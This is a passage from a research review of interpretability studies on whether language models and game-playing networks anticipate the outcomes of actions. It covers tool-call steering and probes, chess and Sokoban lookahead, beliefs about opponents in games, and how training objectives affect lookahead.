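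The model tends to call a tool by default, and verbs like "discuss" suppress the call. The researchers had expected verbs like "write" to trigger it. The probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral request and 0.004 with an analysis verb. The default came mainly from the formatting instructions. Without them the model almost never made a call, and with them alone it almost always did, even when asked to discuss something.

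The features that suppress calls respond to analysis verbs and to signs that no tool is needed. Switching off the five strongest raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 0% to 25.5%, so the features have a causal effect. The researchers don't claim to have found a complete circuit, and they leave open how the model combines the request with the instructions. The same general pattern appeared in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although the vector transferred poorly to new tasks in Granite-3.3-8B.

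This account depends on the kind of request and on whether the prompt explains how to write a call. It doesn't require the model to predict what a tool will return. The vector also acts immediately before the token it changes, which is too late to count as forward planning. The result is good evidence of how a model makes a decision, but not of lookahead.

### Four possible actions instead of two

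Both studies classify each response as a call or no call. But a model that decides against a call must still choose between answering, asking for information and declining. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, therefore tracked which action a steered model switched to. They trained a classifier to detect likely errors from the model's activations, and steered the model only when the classifier detected one.

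Researchers steered Qwen3-8B on 87 requests where it had called a tool but should have declined. Steering stopped the call in 52 cases, of which the model declined in 38 and took another wrong action in 14. None of 59 random vectors of the same size did as well, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its size. In Phi-3.5-mini, a method corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions on which it intervened.

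Li and Li also found that the best layer for reading a decision is not always the best layer for changing it. The classifier was about equally accurate across the middle layers, but steering had a much weaker effect at some of them.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

A model may need a tool without calling one, or call one it doesn't need. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate needing a tool from calling one. They made each model answer every task without tools and labeled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. They then trained probes to predict this label from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

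Across six Qwen3 and Llama models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Their AUCs were at least 0.83 within each of the three difficulty levels, so they were not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

These probes predict whether the model can complete a task without the tool. The model may detect this without anticipating the tool's answer. One hard task is to count the ways to choose 40 items from 80. The answer has 24 digits, and a model can detect that the calculation is too large without representing any of them. Other hard tasks are questions about invented people and events. The model cannot predict what the tool will return for these, but it can detect that the names are unfamiliar.

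The models often failed to act on this information. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, such as a statement that it could solve the problem directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Because the model could read the sentence, the improvement shows that the probe is useful, but not that the model's hidden state normally controls its calls.

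*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also distinguishes the need for a tool from the decision to call one. On arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, linear probes at many layers and token positions predicted the decision in nearly every model, with a correlation of at least 0.4 between the predictions and what the model did (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

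One probe comes closer to predicting consequences. Tatsat and Shater (2026) worked on monitoring agents at the bank Barclays. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they used GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to train a probe that classifies the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is usually low risk, creating a record is medium, and sending a message or running a dangerous command is high.

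The researchers assigned these labels using groups of keywords for different kinds of action. A call that sends an email gets the same label whether the email arrives, bounces or goes to the wrong person. The probe could therefore succeed by predicting the type of call, with no information about its outcome. Tatsat and Shater also switched off the most important features in the data given to the probe, which changed the probe's predictions. The model itself ran as usual, and they acknowledge that this test doesn't establish an effect on the model's calls.

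### Choosing between tools

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which tool a model calls. The prompts list the available tools, give the user's request and begin the model's answer, stopping at the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model is already committed to a call and only has to choose the name.

The researchers ran two or three example requests for each tool and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. A tool vector is the average of these states:

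v = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the states for the n example requests. To predict the tool for a new request, they picked the tool vector closest in direction to the new state. To steer from tool a to tool b, they took the difference between the two tool vectors and added a multiple of it to the state h:

d = v(b) − v(a)

h → h + 0.7d

They did this only at the last token of the prompt, then let the model write the rest normally. For example, adding the vector for a search tool and subtracting the one for a weather tool made Gemma 3 4B respond to "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with a search for "weather in Tokyo".

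The main experiment used 15 invented tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs. The researchers tested each pair on a request they hadn't used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the intended tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length succeeded in no more than three of the 210 pairs.

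Many of the failures occurred because Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer, where a change affects only the scores for the next token. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. Steering a weather request toward `get_news` could make the model write "get", which it would have written anyway, but it then continued with "weather". For this reason, steering could not switch the tool in 45 of the 210 pairs. In the remaining 165, the models switched tools 72% to 99% of the time.

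### More than a boost to the name

Steering at the last layer could work merely by raising the score of the intended tool's name, in which case we would learn little about how the model chooses. To test this, Wu and colleagues used the model's output weights to build a second direction that only favors the name. They compared the two directions at different layers in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

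The tool vectors switched more calls than the name-raising direction in the middle layers, but the name-raising direction worked at least as well at the last layer. The researchers then removed every part of the steering vector that directly favored any of the 15 names and rescaled the rest to the original length. This kept 92% to 100% of the successful switches at the middle layers where the tool vectors had the largest advantage, but left at most two out of 210 at the last layer.

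Part of the tool vector therefore acts on an earlier stage of the choice, which later layers turn into the tool's name. The tool vectors have a relative advantage in the middle layers, but steering was most effective at the last layer. The main reported result, 56% to 78%, comes from that layer, where favoring the name explains the effect.

Activation patching gives some evidence about what the models do without steering. For two requests that needed different tools, the researchers copied the difference between the last-token states from one run into the other. They measured how far this closed the gap between the scores for the two tools. At the layers where copying the whole difference had a clear effect, copying only the part along the steering vector recovered 30% to 84% of that effect. The models' unsteered states therefore also differ along this direction, although other differences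 contribute to the choice of tool.

The researchers also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks to find which components contribute. In Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads in the middle of the network had the largest effects. In Qwen 3 4B, heads and MLP blocks were about equally important, and no component stood out as clearly. The researchers describe these components as parts that carry the preference, not as a complete circuit.

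### What a tool vector represents

Tool vectors may mostly encode the subject of the request. On BFCL, BGE-small, a separate text encoder that sees only the request, identified the right tool in 81% of cases, compared with 53% to 82% for predictions from the models' own states. Information can also be readable from a model's activations without being used. Several base models, which have had no instruction tuning, wrote the correct tool name in at most 10% of cases, although the right tool could be read from their activations in 61% to 82%.

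Other experiments show that subject matter is only part of the explanation. When all the tools concerned airlines, steering still switched 52% of calls in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B. Wu and colleagues also removed the tool that a request called for, so the model had to choose a substitute. The model's state after the removal predicted the substitute better than its state before, though neither was very accurate. The model's state therefore reflects the available tools as well as the request.

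The vectors are also imprecise. Steering never switched between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are nearly parallel. It also failed to switch between ten similar tools for sports data. With real tools from the ToolBench collection, steering usually made the models call a tool from the right group, such as finance, but it made the eight larger models call the exact tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs. This is partly because the names of tools in a group begin with the same token. But a vector for the whole group gave the same successes and failures, so the steering here carried no information about which tool in the group to use.

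This lack of precision matters for planning because similar tools can have very different results. An email and a text message go to different places, and one finance tool may have the data a user needs while another doesn't. A model that chose tools by their results would need to tell similar ones apart.

### Arguments that follow the name

After a successful switch, some models also change the arguments to suit the new tool. They could do this without having planned the whole call, because the arguments come after the name. A model that has just written `search` can work out from the prompt that the search tool needs a query.

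To test whether the new tool name alone could explain the change in arguments, Wu and colleagues wrote it into the prompt without steering. On Gemma 3 4B, the arguments had the right form in 70% of cases with either method. On Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 27% with the name written in and 23% with steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were 53% and 43%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the calls that steering had switched. The name alone can therefore explain the change.

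The arguments in the calls also suggest that the models were merely filling in the tool's fields. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to set an alarm for 7 a.m. but steered toward a stock-price tool, it requested the price of Apple shares, which the user had never mentioned. When it was steered toward a directions tool, it requested a route to the nearest hospital. Both calls look plausible, but neither could serve the request.

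The researchers also tried to steer Gemma 3 4B to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool. In 30 trials, no argument changed. They steered only at the token before the tool's name, so the model may choose the city later, when it reaches that argument. It could also copy the city from the request, in which case it would not need to represent the city earlier.

### Tool names and rhymes

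Researchers have found, for both tool calls and verse, that a choice is present in the activations before it appears in the text, and that changing the activations changes the choice. Wu and colleagues build their vectors in much the same way as Maar and colleagues.

A tool vector changes the next token, so it acts early in the network's layers but not early in the text. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching the line break changes a rhyme several words later. By the definitions used for verse, a model that settles on a tool's name just before writing it may only be improvising. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes predict a decision hundreds of tokens ahead, but their steering continued until the model made that decision. To establish forward planning, they would need to change the model's state before the reasoning and not intervene afterward.

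The movement of information in Qwen3-8B from the verb to the end of the prompt also resembles the handoff that Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B, but it is much less surprising. The model chooses its first output token at the end of the prompt, so information about that token has to get there. Most of the models Ma and Rui tested, by contrast, rhyme without using the line break.

None of the tool studies tests backward planning under the conditions that made the evidence for it convincing in verse. A planned rhyme comes at the end of a line and can affect the words before it, whereas a tool's name comes before its arguments in the call. A closer parallel would be a model that looks up a customer's number because it plans to cancel that customer's order two steps later. Researchers could change the model's representation of the cancellation and see whether it still looked up the number. Even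 this would only test planning toward another call that the model writes.

### The missing evidence about results

Most of these experiments scored only the tool call, so they could not have detected whether the model was planning for the call's result. In their steering trials, Wu and colleagues checked which tool name the model wrote, but not whether the tool would have worked. The researchers who found the tool-call vector did not test whether the model chose a suitable tool, gave it valid arguments or completed the task.

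A tool vector might still contain information about an expected result. All the example requests for a weather tool lead to a weather report, so their average could include information about the expected report, along with the request's subject and the tool's name. Steering with the vector changes all of these together, so if the call changes, there is no way to tell whether the information about the report contributed.

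Predicting that a call will be wrong differs from expecting a bad result. Wu and colleagues found that calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was almost equally close to two tool vectors, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. They counted a call as wrong if it named the wrong tool, so their measure doesn't cover correct calls that return an error or nothing useful. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes an attempt to detect tool-calling errors in 18 models from activations recorded while each model processed the prompt together with its finished response, so the model's input already included the call.

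Searches of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no study that decodes a model's expected tool result before the call, or changes that expectation to see whether the call changes. The best-known evidence on tool calls does not include such a study, though one may exist elsewhere.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the next moves of GPT-OSS-20B acting as an agent. The best probe predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy from the model's state after reasoning and 41.5% from its state before, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of more than about five moves, the state before reasoning was the better predictor. The model may therefore have a rough plan before it reasons, but the probes predict its own moves, not how the environment will respond.

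A model can also learn to predict tool results as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to write what the environment will return, given the history of a task and an agent's latest action. In one example, the agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out how much memory the script will use and write the resulting out-of-memory error. Such a model writes the tool result itself, as it would write a rhyme. But it is given the action before it predicts the result, whereas an agent that plans for a result has to use its expectation to choose the action.

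An example from Wu and colleagues shows how easily a model's ability to work out a tool's result could be mistaken for planning with that result. When they steered Gemma 3 4B from a calculator to a translation tool, it answered a request to calculate 15 × 37 with a translation call that included an extra argument, `"result": "555"`. That is the correct product, so the model could work out what the calculator would have returned. But it wrote the number after choosing the tool, and the experiment doesn't show that it had the number earlier or used it to make that choice.

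## Studies of planning over outcomes in games and agents

In a game or a simulated shop, an action's success depends on what happens after it, which is not the case in most of the tool-call experiments. Researchers can therefore test whether a network represents that later event and whether the representation affects the action. The clearest positive results come from networks trained to play chess and Sokoban. In language models that act as agents, probes often find information that favors a better action than the one the model takes.

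### A chess network that uses later moves

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

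The network outputs one move and then starts again from the next position, so it cannot store a plan and carry it out later. If it looks ahead, a future move must affect its choice of the current one, which is the chess counterpart of backward planning.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved but a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third.

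For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

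Head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the lines a particular piece can move on. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested this way. In the example, this would stop the network from computing what a rook on h4 attacks. A probe also predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

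The network does not choose the opponent's reply, so that reply is the closest parallel to a tool result. Patching the reply's landing square did not have a similarly large effect. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. The evidence for lookahead in this network is therefore strongest for its own later moves.

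*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network uses similar mechanisms at different distances and considers more than one line of play, but its lookahead varies greatly between positions.

### Winning moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes computes the winning move and then plays another. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move each would produce. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Under the same selection criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

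When the researchers repeated the chess experiments on these "forgotten" puzzles, they found the same signs of lookahead. Patching the third move's square or cutting the single attention weight still lowered the probability of the correct move. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The winning line sacrifices material in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

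This result doesn't prove that a preference for safety overrode the lookahead. On a general set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The steering may just make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles that reward sacrifices.

The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the network's move. But each estimate applies to a position already on the board, so this shows that the network can recognize the better outcome, which is easier than foreseeing it.

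### Editable plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for simulating the game. Its recurrent network has a memory laid out like the 8-by-8 board and updates that memory three times before each move.

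The researchers trained linear probes on the memory at each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the other the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

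| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The experiment shows that changing a predicted effect on the boxes can change what the agent does. It does not show that a single edit to a stored plan would last, because the researchers added the "never" vectors at every step. Giving the agent extra time before its first move made the decoded plans more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was refining them.

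Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how a separately trained agent of the same design builds its plans. They found that they could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels in the memory represent directions of movement. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right from there. The agent builds a route as follows:

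1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate short path segments beside them.
2. Other filters extend the segments, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters spread back along a blocked path until another route can replace it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Planning for a tool result would require this kind of backward extension, but researchers have so far traced it in detail only in small networks like this one.

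Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous update lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%. They also cite their 2024 finding that the agent often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses.

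Editing the channels changed the agent's next action more reliably than steering along probe directions. For box movements, editing succeeded 86.3% of the time and steering 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. If steering along a probe's direction has a weak effect, the probe may therefore have found the wrong direction, even if the network uses the information.

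### Limits of the comparison with language models

These networks show that training can produce lookahead over consequences without anyone building it in. They provide much less evidence about models trained on text, partly because their training rewards lookahead more directly. Leela learns to match the moves a search program favored, so its training targets already reflect a search through future positions. The Sokoban agent earns its reward by solving levels. A model trained on text benefits from lookahead only where anticipating later text helps it predict the text that comes before.

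The board also makes planning easier to represent. Every square has a fixed place in the network, so the Sokoban agent can extend a plan at each update by moving activity to a neighboring square. A file system or a web search has no such fixed layout. Leela is a transformer, like a language model, but each of its squares can attend to every other square, whereas a token in a typical language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

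Jenner and colleagues say that their results do not allow immediate conclusions about large language models. Neither game network learned to write verse, so neither could reuse mechanisms for doing so.

### Block-stacking plans and fine-tuned planners

Early work on language models used block-stacking puzzles, in which the solver moves one block at a time to form the required stacks. Men and colleagues (2024) asked in *Unlocking the Future* whether fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B have a lookahead mechanism and use it. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) write in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* that this study greatly simplified planning by turning it into a fill-in-the-blank classification problem.

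Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans for block stacking and a simplified delivery problem with packages and an airplane. The main versions reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the sizes they had trained on. Their fine-tuning data contained only the goal, the starting state and a list of actions, not the states in between.

The researchers then cut each valid plan off at a random step and added every possible next action in turn, including ones that break the rules. They trained probes on the activations at the added action to predict whether it was valid and what state would result. The validity probes reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 by the middle layers. The state probes were perfect on whether the robot arm was empty but much less accurate on which block was on top of which.

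This is evidence that the model works out some consequences of an action. But the probes read the action's own tokens, so the action was already in the text. A model could evaluate each action while reading it, without comparing possible outcomes before choosing an action. The researchers did not alter these representations, and they state that they did not test whether the representations causally affect the model's predictions.

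The study compared the probes with the probabilities the models gave to actions. Models trained on optimal plans ranked all valid actions above all invalid ones in only 9% of block-stacking tests and 4% of delivery tests, even though probes on the same models distinguished valid from invalid actions well. After training on random sequences of valid actions, the figures were 80% and 82%.

The low figures may reflect how the models were trained rather than a failure to use what they represented. A model trained on optimal plans puts almost all its probability on one next action, and nothing in its training requires it to rank valid but useless actions above invalid ones. Good scores on this test also did not guarantee good planning. Models trained on plain random sequences reached none of the goals on problems with six to ten blocks, more than they had trained on, although the validity probes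 still worked well.

### Beliefs about an opponent

An opponent's next move, like a tool result, comes from outside the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent picks each with a fixed but hidden probability. The model sees the payoffs and the history of play and replies with a single letter. The other two were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word.

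The researchers use "belief" to mean the information about a hidden fact, such as the opponent's probability of choosing A, that a probe can read at the end of the prompt. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked.

To test whether these beliefs affect actions, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models along the probes' directions. They compared the steered choices with those the models made in games where the new belief was true. In the two-action game, steering moved the models' choices closer to those comparison choices in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss 20B stayed at about chance. The Chameleon results were also at chance, but the researchers had to use a cruder steering vector that had performed poorly as a probe.

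They also calculated which action would have earned the most if each decoded belief were correct. In the two-action game, this action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded beliefs would have gained 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

This gap is less surprising given that the decoded belief may be little more than a count of the opponent's past actions. The opponent's strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which it chose each action, and a linear predictor given only the history did nearly as well as the probe. The researchers then calculated the best action from this belief themselves, a step the models may find hard.

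Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The models also tended to favor a particular action letter. So some of the loss probably arises when a model works out which action suits its belief, even if it has access to that belief.

The opponent in the two-action game also moves without seeing the model's choice, so the model needs only one prediction of the opponent's move. A tool's result, however, depends on the call, so a model that chooses a call for its result needs a separate prediction for each call it might make.

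### Values that do not decide the action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for expectations that differ by action. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the reward an agent can expect after taking it. The researchers compared the values of possible actions in two environments, using Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

In Grid, the model crosses a 5-by-5 map one cell at a time. Each step reveals only neighboring cells, but the prompt records everything discovered so far. A move has a higher value if it leaves a shorter path to the goal, counting unknown cells as free. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the model searches and clicks to find a product that fits an instruction. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final rewards.

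They trained linear probes to identify the better action from activations recorded before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often the probe identified the better action while the model preferred a worse one. It also gives the results of a later steering experiment, as success rates for Grid and average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 for WebShop.

| Task and model | Probe right, model wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering |
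|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of Grid cases and 12.7% of WebShop cases.

Luo and colleagues first tried to change the models' choices by steering along the probe's direction. An edit just large enough to change the decoded values as desired had little effect on the choices. Larger edits worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

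They then learned a different direction from the way activations vary when values do. In Grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was either blocked or free. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the change in activations, Δh, from the change in decoded values, Δv:

Δh ≈ B Δv

To make the model favor an action, they chose a desired change in the values, δv, and edited the activations h with a strength of α:

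h → h + αB δv

In WebShop, Natural Value Transport fits B to differences between two products on the same page. The resulting edit shifted preferences more consistently than random vectors or a scrambled version of the same edit, particularly in later layers. For the results in the table, a probe picked the better action at each decision and the edit pushed the model toward it.

The Grid results improved for all three models, but each figure comes from only 100 maps, so the rise from 58% to 64% is a difference of six maps. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scored valid move, which may explain some of the improvement.

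It is also unclear how much of the value the models computed themselves. The prompt contains the known map, and another probe could recover it almost completely from the activations, so the value probe may itself compute some of the distances from the map. On cells where the agent needs a detour, the value probe outperformed a rule that ignores obstacles, so the activations probably contain more than the obstacle-free distance to the goal. But the researchers report no comparison with a probe trained directly on the map, the kind of check Sobotka and colleagues made with the history of play. In WebShop, matching the words of the instruction to the products was already a strong baseline.

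Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may alter more than the value information. In Grid, for example, the paired prompts differ in whether a cell is blocked, so adding the difference between their activations could make the model act as if an obstacle were in its way. The experiment shows that activations related to value can influence the action, but it doesn't show that the model had been comparing values and ignoring the result.

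### Representing an outcome and acting on it

A network can represent an outcome without using it to choose an action. The forgotten chess puzzles come closest to demonstrating this. In these puzzles, the correct move ranks first in an intermediate layer and lookahead contributes to its score, but the network plays a different move. Most open models also represent rhyme information at the line break without using it. Probes can predict whether a coding agent's program will pass its tests, but they don't show whether the agent uses that information.

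If a model uses an expected outcome to choose an action, changing only its representation of that outcome should change the action to suit. If the model represents the outcome but doesn't use it, this change should have little effect, although stating the outcome in the prompt might still change the action. Sobotka and colleagues found roughly this second pattern, with weak effects from steering and strong effects from text.

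A model may still use the expected outcome when an intervention on a probe direction fails, because it may read that information along a direction the probe missed. The Sokoban channels and Natural Value Transport both changed actions more reliably than the corresponding probe directions did. A negative result is therefore more convincing if it also holds when researchers patch in activations from a run where the expected outcome was different.

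Good choices do not prove that a model represents the outcome, either. Sobotka and colleagues also ran games in which the opponent was one of two types. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where probes were worst at distinguishing the types. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and the opponent's past actions, without first working out which type they were facing. Similarly, a model could choose tool calls without anticipating what they will return.

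## Training signals and what fine-tuning keeps

Most language-model training rewards lookahead less directly than the Sokoban agent's training did. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to make each next token in a large body of text more probable. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that can call tools. Whether anticipating a tool's result helps at any stage depends on which tokens count toward the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

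### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In pretraining, each position in a text has its own loss, which is high if the model gave the actual next token a low probability and doesn't measure anything further ahead. But later positions can use attention to read what the network computed at earlier ones, so changing an early computation also changes later losses.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by treating the weights used at each position as if they were different weights. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j and θᵢ the weights as used at position i. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is then a sum over pairs of positions:

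∇ℓ = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve the prediction at each position, while the terms with i < j change what the model computes at position i so that it predicts better at a later position j.

A model's activations could therefore come to contain information about later tokens in two ways. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that is useful only at later ones, and only the terms with i < j can encourage this. In what Wu, Morris and Levine call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps the model predict the next token also happens to help it predict later ones.

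To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models without the i < j terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier computations, but training never adjusts them to be useful later. The difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one shows how much pre-caching helps.

In one artificial task, the model reads a random number x and a switch at each position. If the switch is off, it must output x. If the switch is on, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can compute this sum by calculating each sine when the number arrives and adding the sines up later. The normally trained models learned to do so even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). At 1%, the normal model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering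 zero.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. The researchers trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, so at this size breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions gain from earlier ones.

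The gap grew with model size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from normally pretrained models, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn pre-caching. The training texts were all only 64 tokens long, which is enough for a couplet, but an agent may reason for hundreds of tokens before it calls a tool.

The rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B looks like pre-caching, because the first word of the next line seldom depends on the rhyme. The "accountant" feature, by contrast, is active just before the article, where it immediately helps the model predict "an". Hanna and Ameisen note that Wu, Morris and Levine focus on representations that don't help with the next token, while Hanna and Ameisen's own definition of planning doesn't require this. Backward planning, as they define it, can therefore develop from the i = j terms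 alone.

The same applies to tool calls. If representing the expected result helps a model predict the next call in its training text, training will encourage that representation even if the loss is computed only on the call.

### Teacher forcing

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, which means the model always predicts the next token from the real text so far, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

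A path-finding task demonstrates the problem. Each graph has a start node with several arms of equal length, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The model reads the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. To choose the first node after the start, it has to trace the path back from the goal. Every later node is easy, because the model can find the previous node in the list and copy the one it leads to.

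During training, the correct previous node is always in the input, so the model soon learns to copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. After that, only the loss on the first node trains the model to trace the path back. That loss doesn't reward partial progress, because one wrong step in the tracing usually leads to the wrong arm. With C candidate operations at each of l steps, training may have to search Cˡ combinations to find the right one.

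The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. When given a first node on the wrong arm, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end.

Two changes to the training showed that the task itself was not too hard. Models trained to write the path backward, from goal to start, could solve it. The second change replaced the answer in the input with placeholder tokens, so the model had nothing to copy from. Most models trained this way failed to fit even the training data, but those that succeeded on easier graphs also solved new ones. In the case the researchers examined, the model learned the later nodes first.

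A tool transcript resembles this task. When the model predicts its final answer, the real result is already in the text, so the model can read it without having anticipated it. This is legitimate because the result will also be there when the model is in use, but the loss on the answer therefore does little to train the model to work out the result beforehand. Looking ahead would help earlier, when the model writes the call, as it would at the first node.

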